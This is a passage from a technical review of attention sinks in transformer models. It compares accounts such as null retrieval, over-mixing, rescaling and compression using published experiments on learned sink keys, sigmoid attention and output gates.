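The same kind of vector can also be harmful. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into a sequence of 50 robot actions. Earlier work had described the first and last action tokens as sinks. Zheng and colleagues found that these two tokens together received only 5.4% of the attention that went to actions (an even share would be 4%), and that their value vectors had ordinary length.

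The BOS token fit the profile of a sink, since it received a lot of attention and had a short value vector. But setting that vector to zero raised the robot's success rate on simulated kitchen tasks by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another. In one test, the unmodified model succeeded in 45.2% of episodes.

The intervention would have made no difference if the sink were empty, and would have made the robot worse if the sink supplied a useful constant. The value must therefore have affected behaviour despite being short, and it seems to have been harmful in this model. The result comes from one set of trained weights and five tasks, and the two estimates are far apart. Two runs of the same unmodified model gave different outcomes in 7% to 11% of episodes.

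### Do many small outputs add up?

Contributions that are negligible individually can still matter when hundreds of heads make them. Suppose each of the 32 heads in a layer writes a vector of length 0.1. The sum has a length of about 0.57 if the vectors point in unrelated directions, and 3.2 if they all point the same way. Over 30 such layers, the totals would be about 3.1 and 96.

A head that attends to BOS writes in the same direction at every token of every text, so its contributions don't average out over a text as random errors would. But the total hardly varies, so later layers can easily learn to subtract it or use it. The model can then come to depend on this total, even though no single head's output looks important.

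This helps explain why the experiments seem to disagree. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 17.11% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 175, but they picked the heads with the smallest outputs on each question. Cunningham and Muça Cirone changed the sink's value in 29 layers of the same model, which contain 928 heads. The first experiment removed the entire output of some heads, while the second removed one token's contribution from nearly all the heads.

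The two experiments also used different measures. The first used multiple-choice accuracy and the second used perplexity, which responds to small changes in every prediction. In the pruning results for Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 2.7-fold while average accuracy fell by about four points, so the same change to a model can look much more harmful by one measure than by the other. A direct comparison would set only the sink's value to zero in more and more heads and record both measures at each step.

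## What happens when a head is given another way to output nothing?

When a model has another way to output nothing, the first-token sink usually shrinks or disappears, and the model predicts text about as well as before. Heads still output almost nothing at times, but they do it the new way. Researchers have provided other ways to do this by adding an empty option to the softmax, dropping the rule that attention weights sum to one, or putting a gate on each head's output. Empty options with the same score for every query have worked least well, and some first-token sinks remained.

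### An empty option in the softmax

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues pretrained three models with 160 million parameters each. One was an ordinary model, one used Miller's function, whose extra 1 in the denominator acts as an invisible empty token, and one had a learned sink token, a trainable embedding at the start of every training text. The table gives their perplexity on one book when the cache held 1,024 entries, including any initial tokens kept.

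| Model | None kept | First 1 | First 2 | First 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Miller's function | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

Unlike the model with the learned sink token, the one with Miller's function still needed several initial tokens to reach its best perplexity, so it was probably still using them as sinks. (Its perplexity of 29,214 with none kept is odd, because the extra 1 in the denominator doesn't depend on the cache. The figure would make sense if the test removed the null option along with the first token.)

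A dedicated sink token also made the model more dependent on a sink. The model's perplexity rose to 1,235 when it lost that token, while the ordinary model's rose only to 27.87 when it lost its first tokens.

Gu and colleagues separated the two things that a sink token supplies, a key and a value. In their 60-million-parameter model, they gave each head a learned key $k^*$ with a value $v^*$, which every position can attend to. If $z_{ij}$ is the scaled logit for an ordinary token, the head's output becomes

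$$o_i = \frac{e^{s_i}v^* + \sum_{j\le i} e^{z_{ij}}v_j}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\le i}e^{z_{ij}}},\qquad s_i = \frac{q_i\cdot k^*}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

In one version $v^*$ was learned, and in another it was always zero. A third version had no extra key and added a learned constant vector to each head's output. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink on the extra key and on the first token of the text.

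| Addition to the model | Sink on the addition | Sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18 |
| Learned sink token | 74.12 | 0.00 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.76 | 0.04 |
| Learned key, value of zero | 73.34 | 0.00 |
| Constant vector only | – | 17.53 |

All five models had a validation loss of 3.72 or 3.73. The learned key moved the sink off the first token. A value of zero worked as well as a learned one, so heads in models of this size don't need a constant vector from their sink.

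The last row tests the theory that sinks exist to supply such a vector. If they did, a model that gets one directly should have few sinks, but the share of heads with a first-token sink hardly fell. This result doesn't rule out the tagging account, in which only the tokens that attend to the sink receive its vector, because the added constant is the same at every token.

Unlike the key-bias models, the model with a learned sink token had massive activations, presumably because a sink token has to pass through the layers to get its distinctive key.

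The learned key replaced the first-token sink and Miller's null option did not, probably because the query can raise the learned key's logit. Both options can have a value of exactly zero, but Miller's always has a logit of 0, so a head can choose it only by pushing the logits of all the other tokens far below 0. The two experiments used different models, however, and Xiao and colleagues inferred their result from perplexity.

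### How empty does the option have to be?

If heads use the extra key to output nothing, they should stop attending to it when its value is no longer negligible. Gu and colleagues tested this by fixing $v^*$ at various lengths in two directions, one with all the length in a single entry and the other with it spread evenly over all entries. The table again gives the percentage of heads with a sink.

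| Length of $v^*$ | Single entry: on the key bias | Single entry: on the first token | Spread evenly: on the key bias | Spread evenly: on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34 | 0.00 | 73.34 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 70.03 | 0.06 | 69.74 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 44.43 | 3.71 | 27.99 | 5.93 |
| 20 | 1.51 | 25.88 | 0.00 | 11.21 |

As the value grew, heads stopped using the key bias, and some developed a first-token sink instead. Massive activations also returned. The models avoided the unwanted value with little change in loss, which stayed between 3.71 and 3.73.

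This is some of the best evidence for null retrieval, because the experiment changed only the value. The option's key remained trainable throughout, so an attractive key evidently isn't enough. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble removing a long value's effect from its predictions. Later layers could subtract a constant, but the sink's contribution also depends on its attention weight. If that weight varies between 0.6 and 0.9, a value of length 20 contributes a vector of length 12 to 18.

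Experiments that shared these options between heads support the same conclusion. When the heads shared a learned key and value, the sink tended to move back to the first token. This happened less when they shared only a key, with a value of zero. A zero value adds nothing to any head's output, while a nonzero value that is harmless to one head may disturb the output of another.

### The learned sink score in gpt-oss

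OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a design between Miller's function and a key bias. Each head has a learned number $s$ that competes with the ordinary keys:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{s}+\sum_{m\le i} e^{z_{im}}}$$

Miller's function is the special case $s=0$. Training can raise or lower $s$ for each head, but $s$ is the same for every query.

Lai, Xu and colleagues at the AI company MiniMax tested this type of sink in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), using a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, of which about 1.5 billion are active on any one token. The learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token remained a sink. It did not consistently improve perplexity on text from agent tasks, such as software engineering. They left it out of the final design because it added parameters and complexity without fully removing the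 first-token sinks.

A constant score would suit some heads better than others. It works as a fixed cutoff, which is enough for a head that outputs nothing whenever no key matches well. A head that has to output nothing because the current token doesn't need it must either lower all its logits at once or use a sink whose logit the query can raise, such as the first token. If this is right, the heads that kept their first-token sinks in MiniMax's test should be mostly of the second kind. Lai and colleagues did not check this.

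### Sparse attention keeps its sink

One might also have expected MiniMax's final design to weaken the sink, because it removes most irrelevant tokens before softmax. For each query and group of heads, a small selection module picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and the heads attend only to those 2,048 tokens, even in a text of a million tokens.

The softmax weights over the selected tokens still sum to one. In early versions, Lai and colleagues required the selection to include the first block of the text. When they removed this rule, the module learned to pick that block anyway, with high probability in all layers and heads. In the two layers whose attention weights they plotted, every sampled head gave the first token a substantial share of its attention.

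The selection does make a sink easier to maintain. If all irrelevant keys have a logit of 0, a sink needs a logit of 18.4 to take 99% of the attention over a million tokens, but only 12.2 over 2,048 selected tokens. The required logit also stops growing with the length of the text. But the selected tokens are the best matches, so their logits may be higher than average and the actual reduction smaller.

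The sink also makes the workload very uneven, because nearly every query selects the same early block. The GPU code has to split that block's queries into chunks and spread them across many workers.

### Weights that don't have to sum to one

A more drastic change is to remove the division that forces the weights to sum to one. Gu and colleagues write attention in the general form

$$o_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j\le i} f(z_{ij})\,v_j$$

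In softmax, $f$ is the exponential function and $Z_i$ is the sum of all the $f(z_{ij})$. They trained their 60-million-parameter model with other choices, including sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ELU plus one, which equals $e^z$ for negative $z$ and $z+1$ otherwise.

| Function $f$ | Divide by the sum? | Heads with a sink on the first token (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
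| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24 | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80 | 3.69 |
| None (raw logit) | No | 0.00 | 3.99 |

The clearest comparison is between the two sigmoid rows, which use the same function. The sinks disappear only when the model doesn't divide by the sum, so the exponential function is not the cause of sinks.

Gu and colleagues also found no sinks in a model that did divide by the sum but allowed negative scores. They kept the divisor at 1 or above, so the weights did not have to sum to 1. The model's loss was 3.85, worse than with softmax.

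Without softmax's division, a head has to learn to output almost nothing. With 1,000 irrelevant keys at a logit of 0, each sigmoid weight is 0.5, and the head outputs 500 times the mean of the values. To bring the total weight down to 0.01, it has to lower all 1,000 logits to about −11.5, the same margin that an empty sink needs. This evidently didn't keep the models from training well, since their loss was slightly lower than with softmax.

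For models without the division, Gu and colleagues computed the sink metric from each weight's share of the total. This makes the figures comparable but doesn't show whether the total is large or small. A head that is inactive at most tokens and a head that is active at all of them could both score as having no sink.

In a comparison of two models with a billion parameters each, 45.11% of heads in the model trained with softmax attention had a first-token sink. The model trained with sigmoid attention without normalization had a sink in 2.46% of heads and no massive activations. Supervised fine-tuning of the sigmoid model was also stable.

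Guo and colleagues made a similar change in the Bigram-Backcopy task, replacing softmax with ReLU. They had predicted that this would break the feedback loop between a sink's logit and its value. The trained model solved both parts of the task within about 200 steps, compared with about 1,000 for softmax. Its attention weight on the BOS token stayed at zero throughout, so the token's value received no gradient and did not shrink. A three-layer version did not develop an unusually large BOS hidden state either. The result agrees with Ran-Milo's proof for ReLU attention, but the task is tiny, so Gu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about language models.

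### An empty sink is already a gate

The remaining approach keeps softmax and multiplies the head's output by a number that can be close to zero. It is closer to an ordinary sink than it looks. Suppose that a sink has logit $a$ and a value of zero, and that the other tokens have logits $z_j$. The head's output can be rewritten as

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{z_j}v_j}{e^a+\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \sigma\Big(\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}-a\Big)\cdot\frac{\sum_j e^{z_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

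where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The fraction on the right is what softmax would return if the sink did not exist. The sink multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1, which is near 1 if the other tokens' combined score is well above the sink's and near 0 if it is well below. In the earlier example of 1,000 irrelevant tokens and a sink at 11.5, the factor is 0.01.

An explicit gate computes this factor separately. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* gives the usual form, in which $x_i$ is the hidden state of the current token, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

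$$\tilde o_i = \sigma(W_g x_i)\odot o_i$$

Unlike an empty sink, this gate can shrink some entries of the output and leave others unchanged. But it depends only on the current token's hidden state, so it can't adjust to whether the head's search found a match. A sink can, because its scaling factor includes the logits of the other tokens.

An output gate suits a head that has no use at the current token, but it can handle a failed search only if earlier layers have already recorded that the text contains no match. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer, so no earlier layer can record whether the previous token is an apostrophe, and an output gate could not close the head only when the apostrophe is missing. A gated version of Gemma might therefore keep a sink there or move the function to a later layer.

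### What gating does in trained models

The idea of giving heads a way to do nothing is older than the current gates. Guo and colleagues credit Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) with the "no-op" hypothesis about sinks and with changes to attention that remove extreme activations. Those changes were meant to make models easier to compress.

The best-known results come from Qiu and colleagues (2025), whose gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. The same paper reports that the Qwen3-Next model uses the mechanism. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) add that the model had 15 billion parameters and that, before gating, one of its layers gave the first token 83% of its attention. They also report that the average size of the largest activation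 fell from about 1,053 to about 94 after gating.

When the heads had to share one gate score, the activations shrank, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. This would be expected if different heads need to output nothing at different tokens. A shared gate can only silence all the heads together, so each head would still need its own way to output nothing.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* examines how a gate achieves this. It treats the outputs of a layer as a matrix with one row per token. A sink whose value isn't zero adds multiples of one vector to many rows, which is a pattern of rank 1. Let $s_i$ be the share of token $i$ in this pattern (with the squares summing to 1) and $u$ the direction of the vector. The gate multiplies the pattern's energy, its squared size, by

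$$\alpha = \sum_i s_i^2\,\lVert g_i\odot u\rVert^2$$

where $g_i$ is the gate at token $i$. For example, if the gate is 0.1 at tokens that hold 90% of the pattern and 1 at the rest, $\alpha$ is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The gate removes most of the pattern if it closes at the tokens that attend to the sink.

The researchers measured a layer's output before and after the gate in a one-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before the gate, the main variation in the outputs across tokens often followed the tokens' attention to the sinks. After the gate, this was much less true. The alignment before the gate doesn't prove that the sinks had substantial values. Even with an empty sink, tokens that attend to it less have larger outputs, so the outputs would still vary with attention to the sink.

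The evidence that gates act specifically on sinks is also modest. The gate left 4.7% of the energy in the directions most aligned with the sinks and 4.4% in the least aligned ones, so it shrank both by about the same factor. A difference appeared only after the researchers rescaled every feature to the same variance. The most aligned directions then kept 74.0% of their strength, and the least aligned kept 94.5%.

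A gate can also weaken the effects of a sink without removing it, because it scales down the gradient on the sink's value even if the attention weights stay the same. In the gated Qwen model, recomputing this gradient without the gate, while keeping the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed, showed that the gate had made it much smaller in every layer.

Training Pythia-410M with a gate also lowered average attention to the first token, from 8.4% without the gate to 1.3%. The gradient on the first token's value fell from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average for other tokens, and the paper's measure of massive activations fell from 320 to 67.4.

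### Gates in very small and very long-context models

Kimi K3, a 2026 model with a million-token context window, also uses gates. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 24 of its 93 layers use gated softmax attention. The other 69 use linear attention, which replaces the softmax over all earlier tokens with a running state of fixed size. They note that the published results for Kimi K3 include benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, and that the results of Qiu and colleagues stop at 128,000 tokens. Rizwan and colleagues therefore leave open whether gating still removes sinks at a million tokens.

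Rizwan and colleagues' own experiment can't settle this. Their models had about a million parameters, were trained for 1,500 steps on sequences of 96 tokens, and were tested on sequences of at most 768. A gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but this difference is much smaller than the variation among the three ungated runs, which had shares of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the model of Qiu and colleagues. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that their gates had not learned to close. This is plausible after such short training, but they did not test it by training for longer.

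In the ungated model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768 tokens, but it rose from about 30 times an even share to about 97 times. A falling share in a long text can therefore come from the length alone.

In a second comparison in the same paper, which is more relevant to null retrieval, Rizwan and colleagues retrained the ungated model, counting the loss only at the final answer instead of at every position. The first token's share fell to 4.9%, with little variation between runs, and accuracy was similar (33.3% compared with 32.0%). Most positions no longer had to predict anything, so noise in a head's output there raised the loss much less, and training did less to keep the head quiet. But both models had learned little retrieval, since they barely beat the 25% that a model would score by returning any of the candidate answers in the text.

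In a calibration test, they also varied how much of the text was random. With 15% of positions random, the first token got 9.5% of the attention, and with half of them random it got 43.8%. Null retrieval predicts this increase if less predictable text contains less to look up, but the comparison used only one run per setting.

### Do models lose anything without sinks?

In small models, the changes make almost no difference to performance. The model that Xiao and colleagues trained with a learned sink token scored 45.6% on ARC-Easy and 62.6% on PIQA, compared with 45.2% and 62.2% for the model trained without it. Loss fell at about the same rate in both models.

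Sigmoid attention without the division did slightly better than softmax at 60 million parameters but slightly worse at a billion. At the larger size, its validation loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax, which is about 3% higher perplexity. These differences are small enough to depend on the particular run, so they don't establish a trend with size. It's still unclear whether sigmoid attention would match softmax in much larger models.

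Gates have produced the largest reported gain. Rizwan and colleagues report that the gated 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, while the ungated model scored 31.7. Both models had been extended beyond their training length. One possible reason for the gap is that a sink's logit has to keep growing as the text gets longer, while an output gate can stay closed at any length.

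But a gate also adds parameters and another nonlinear step, and Qiu and colleagues attribute its benefits partly to the nonlinearity. A gated model could therefore improve for reasons unrelated to its sinks. Adding a zero-valued key bias to the same model would help separate these explanations, because it gives heads an empty option without otherwise changing the output.

### What the missing sink proves

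A head may still output nothing after its first-token sink disappears. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, 73% of heads had a sink on a key bias with a zero value, compared with 18% that had one on the first token in the ordinary model. Sinks were far more common when the architecture provided an empty option than when the model had to learn one.

The loss improved by only 0.01, so the additional near-zero outputs helped little at that model size. Some heads in the ordinary model may already have produced near-zero outputs in other ways, such as by attending to a sink on a later token or averaging many values that nearly cancel.

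The gates of Qiu and colleagues appear to do the same thing, since their average value was only 0.116. This average is not conclusive, because the model could use larger value vectors to compensate for a gate that is always nearly closed. A better test would be whether the gate closes at some tokens and opens at others. For sigmoid attention, the corresponding measurement would be the total weight at each token, which the sink metric leaves out.

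These results support one part of the null retrieval account, that heads need a way to output nothing. They don't show that this is the only function of sinks in ordinary models, since a replacement could take over several functions at once. A closed gate, for example, also reduces mixing between tokens.

Fesser and colleagues showed that an off switch doesn't replace every kind of sink in vision transformers. Gating eliminated the sinks they had classed as no-ops but increased the number of broadcast sinks. They then gave the model a separate pathway for shared information, which reduced the broadcast sinks that gating had induced. Of the variants they tested, the one with both a gate and this pathway was best at predicting labels for individual parts of an image, even though some broadcast sinks remained.

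A more direct test would compare two language models trained on the same data, one with output gates and one without. If sinks are mostly a substitute for a gate, the gates should close at the same kinds of token where heads in the ungated model attend to the sink. Heads may not correspond between the two models, so the comparison would have to match them by function, for example by finding the head in each model that links verbs to their objects.

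## Could sinks serve to limit mixing or to rescale activations instead?

Sinks could do either, and neither function rules out null retrieval. Null retrieval describes what a single head does when it has nothing to add. The over-mixing account explains why a deep network benefits when many of its heads add nothing, and in the rescaling account, the sink scales everything else in the softmax up or down. Most of the evidence for these two accounts also fits null retrieval, so only a few observations can distinguish them from it.

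### How repeated mixing makes tokens alike

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph*, compares attention to stirring paint, where dabs of different colours first form swirls and eventually become a single colour. In a network of attention layers without MLPs or residual connections, the tokens' vectors approach one common vector exponentially fast as layers are added. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

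Residual connections slow the collapse but may not prevent it. As an invented example, take a layer with one head whose values are simply the hidden states. Each token gives an empty sink the weight $w$ and spreads the rest evenly over the $n$ ordinary tokens. If we ignore the causal mask, normalisation and MLPs, the layer computes

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + (1-w)\,\bar h$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean of the ordinary tokens. The difference between any two tokens never changes, but the mean they share grows by a factor of $2-w$ in every layer. Over 32 layers without a sink, it grows about 4.3 billion times, and after normalisation the tokens would be practically identical. With 90% of the attention on the sink, the mean grows 21 times, and with 99% it grows only 1.4 times.

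The sink helps only because of the residual connection. Without it, a head that attended to the sink from every position would replace every token with the same vector, which would speed up the collapse. A trained value matrix could also counter the collapse by removing the part that all tokens share.

Long texts cause a related problem called over-squashing, in which information from more and more tokens has to fit into one vector of fixed size. The last token is the most exposed because it can attend to the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from it. Lee describes how two long texts that differ only in their last token can end up with nearly the same final vector.

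### A bound on how far a change can spread

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by asking how much token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers changes when the input vector of token $i$ changes slightly. By the chain rule, this sensitivity is a sum over all the paths that a change can take from $i$ to $j$, visiting one token in each layer. They bound it by

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{\text{steps } k\to m}\Big(\sum_{\text{heads}} a_{mk} + \delta_{mk}\Big)$$

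Here $a_{mk}$ is token $m$'s attention weight on token $k$, and $\delta_{mk}$, which is 1 if they are the same token and 0 otherwise, accounts for the residual connection. The constant $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change.

The first token attends only to itself, so no path from another token can pass through it. Any attention that a head spends there drops out of the sum. In the example with one head, and with $C=1$, the sum for two different tokens is

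$$\frac{(2-w)^L-1}{n}$$

With 100 tokens and 32 layers, this is about 43 million without a sink and 0.004 with 99% of the attention on the sink.

The bound doesn't require the sink's value vector to be small. In a causal model, the first token's value doesn't depend on later tokens, so attending to it can't transmit changes in those tokens, however large the value is. But a large value would add a large shared vector to every token and make them more alike, so a small one is still better for preventing rank collapse.

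The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model changing a word also changes the queries and keys. It also leaves out normalisation. Because it gives only an upper bound, a large bound doesn't show that the actual sensitivity is large.

Barbero and colleagues conclude that models should develop stronger sinks when they are larger or train on longer texts. The formula makes the link to depth clear, but not the link to length, because $n$ is in the denominator in the example, so each token's influence falls as the text grows. The prediction about length depends more on the separate result that softmax attention can't stay sharp as its input grows, so each head blends more tokens.

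Low sensitivity can also be a problem. Lee uses the same derivative to detect over-squashing, where a value near zero means that the model has lost a token's information. A model therefore needs heads that are mostly inactive but still respond strongly to the few tokens that matter, as heads that switch between dormant and active would.

### Tests of the over-mixing account

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare, changed the word "greatest" to "best", and measured how much every token's hidden state changed in each layer. The change spread little when the text began with BOS, but affected the other tokens much more when they removed it. Removing BOS also made the attention patterns they plotted smoother.

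In a second test, they asked the model to add up longer and longer lists of numbers and measured how far the final hidden states lay from their mean. The states were more spread out with BOS than without it, and the gap grew with prompt length.

Null retrieval predicts the same results. Without a sink, a head that finds no match returns an average of all the values it can attend to, so changing any word affects the output at later positions. Removing BOS may also have damaged the model in other ways. Among the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, those trained with BOS always at the start became far worse at predicting text without it. The perturbation test used only one paragraph and changed only one word.

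To test the effect of context length, they changed the training instead of the input, training 120-million-parameter models on sequences of different lengths with 5 billion tokens each. The models trained on 128-token sequences developed essentially no sinks. The share of heads with sinks rose with sequence length and then levelled off. Validation losses were comparable across the models.

Part of this trend could come from the measurement. They seem to have tested every model on the first 64 tokens of each text. Suppose two heads, one trained on sequences of about 128 tokens and the other on sequences of about 2,048, each give the sink 20% of their attention at the end of a training sequence, when all other logits are 0. The sink's logit is 3.5 in the first head and 6.2 in the second. Over 64 tokens, those logits give the sink 33% and 89% of the attention. A model trained on long texts would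 appear to have much stronger sinks, even if its heads gave the sink no more attention at the lengths it was trained on.

Barbero and colleagues compared the three Llama 3.1 models on 170 texts to study the effect of model size. They counted a head as a sink only if it gave BOS more than 80% of its attention on average.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% |
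| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% |

The last figure is the source of the claim that 80% of the heads in the 405B model have a sink. It is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of the attention. The share also depends on the threshold. At the usual 0.3, more than nine in ten heads of the 8B model already have a sink, so the share can't be much higher in the larger models, but their sinks are stronger.

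The comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the larger models also have more heads in each layer. The 405B model has 16,128 heads and the 8B model has 1,024, so the larger model may have more specialised heads, which would have nothing to retrieve for most tokens. Null retrieval would then predict the same trend. Of the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia showed such a trend.

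### Outliers as a way to rescale

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that extreme values in a model serve to shrink the other values. Normalisation divides by a total that includes the extreme value, so raising that value scales down the rest. In attention, raising the sink's logit increases the softmax denominator, which reduces the attention weights on the other tokens.

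They argue that the same thing happens in the hidden states, where the total is the vector's length. In many models, a few fixed entries are unusually large at nearly every token, and Qiu and colleagues call these residual sinks. Massive activations, by contrast, occur mainly at the sink token. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a learned sink score in every head and no massive activations, but it still has residual sinks.

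Suppose that one entry of a hidden state $h$ makes up a fraction $r$ of its length. After dividing by the length, the normalisation layer multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If the largest weight is $\lambda$ and the outlier's weight is at most $\epsilon\lambda$, the typical size of the normalised entries is at most

$$\lambda\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

Qiu and colleagues found weights as low as 0.006 for the outlier entries, compared with an average of 1. With $\epsilon$ = 0.006, the limit is 0.44$\lambda$ when $r$ is 0.9 and 0.14$\lambda$ when $r$ is 0.99.

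These learned weights are good evidence for rescaling. A model that makes an entry huge before normalisation and almost erases it afterwards can hardly be using it to carry information, so the entry probably matters through the divisor. Similarly, a sink token has a high logit and a small value. Qiu and colleagues also gave models a learned multiplier for each entry just before normalisation. In one such model, the multiplier enlarged an entry 7.19 times and the weight after normalisation shrank it to 0.06 of its size, so the outlier had moved from the hidden state into the model's parameters.

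If outliers serve to rescale activations, capping them should hurt the model. Removing normalisation should make them disappear, but the model should get worse because it can no longer rescale. Adding a gate should make them unnecessary without making the model worse. Qiu and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
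|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Hidden states capped at 10 or 100 | – | Training failed |
| Hidden states capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gate on attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gate on attention, hidden states capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Normalisation layers replaced by a tanh function | 73 | 2.216 |
| The same, with gates on attention and after the tanh | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gates on attention and after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

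The most informative result is that an ordinary model can't train with activations capped at 100, while a model with gated attention can train with a cap of 10 and loses almost nothing. The ordinary model probably needs large activations to build its sink token. This supports the rescaling account, but it fits null retrieval equally well, because the gate gives each head another way to output nothing.

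The tanh function treats each entry separately, so one large entry can't shrink the others. That model's high loss may partly reflect its learning rate, which had to be about a ninth of the ordinary one for training to succeed. Adding gates removed most of the difference.

The evidence is weaker for normalisation inside attention. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with linear attention, which has no softmax denominator, and it had a lower loss (1.933) than the ordinary model. Gu and colleagues' small sigmoid models, which also don't divide by a sum, did as well as those with softmax. Linear attention differs from softmax attention in other ways, but in these experiments only removing layer normalisation did serious harm.

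Removing outliers doesn't seem to improve a model by itself. A gate after normalisation that multiplied the whole vector by one number reduced the residual sinks about as much as a gate with a separate number for each entry, but only the entry-by-entry gate clearly improved performance.

Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why models need this rescaling. Null retrieval could explain why attention heads need it, since a head often has nothing useful to add. Null retrieval also involves the same arithmetic as rescaling, because a sink with a value of zero multiplies the head's output by a factor between 0 and 1.

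The two accounts differ in how a head should use that factor. Under null retrieval, it should be near 0 when nothing matches and near 1 when something does. A head that uses its sink to rescale could need any factor, even at a token where it has found a match. GPT-2 medium has neurons that raise or lower a head's attention to BOS, and these could be used for such rescaling. Plotting the factor over many tokens for each head would help distinguish the accounts, since null retrieval should produce two clusters and rescaling a continuous range.

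### Sinks as reference points

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, interpret sinks as reference points, like the origin of a coordinate system, that let a model place tokens relative to one another. In their account, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models have a single reference point at the start of the text, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 have several weaker ones, and BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have one at each end.

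Most of their evidence describes attention patterns in existing models, measured on Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. For example, they found 120 heads in Llama-3.2-3B that specialise in one token, always the first, but only seven in Qwen2.5-7B, most of which specialise in commas. This shows where the sinks are, but not whether other tokens use them as reference points.

The proposed mechanism also has problems. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the first token's special status to rotary encoding, which leaves position 0 unrotated. But rotary encoding affects a logit only through the difference between the query's rotation and the key's, so rotating every token by the same extra angle would change nothing. In the rotary encoding experiments described earlier, changing the rotation of the first token's key also had little effect on the sink in most models.

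They give the example of comparing "mouse" and "cat" by way of the BOS token. But the BOS token's value is the same in every text, so attending to it can only add some amount of the same vector to both words. A useful reference point would therefore need a non-negligible value, whereas null retrieval requires a negligible one. Gu and colleagues' small models did not need such a reference point, since they worked as well with a key whose value was zero as with one whose value was learned.

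### Sinks and compressed middle layers

In the middle layers of many language models, a text's hidden states seem to vary along only a few directions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, attribute both this compression and the sinks to massive activations. Two of them, Arroyo and Barbero, also worked on the over-mixing account.

They put the hidden states of a text into a matrix with one row per token. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS row and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows. Then the main direction accounts for at least

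$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

of the total, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other rows line up with BOS. If 1,000 ordinary tokens have length 1 and BOS has length 100, the share is at least 91% even when $\alpha$ is 0.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested six models on about 7,500 maths problems, using an entropy measure that is low when a few directions dominate the activations. From layer to layer, entropy fell as the BOS state grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.9. The correlation between BOS length and sinks was weaker, at 0.58. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to BOS in LLaMA3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero.

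*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar surge and compression at layer 11 of Evo, a model trained on genomes, and recommends taking representations from layer 10, before the compression.

The ordinary tokens could be as varied as before, despite the measured compression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$ in the compressed layers, so nearly all of the effect comes from the very large BOS row. Recomputing the entropy without that row would test this.

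Compression is also unlikely to be the purpose of sinks, because models can have sinks without massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that early layers mix information broadly, middle layers use sinks as approximate no-ops to stop the mixing, and late layers refine the prediction. They don't present compression as a rival to null retrieval.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

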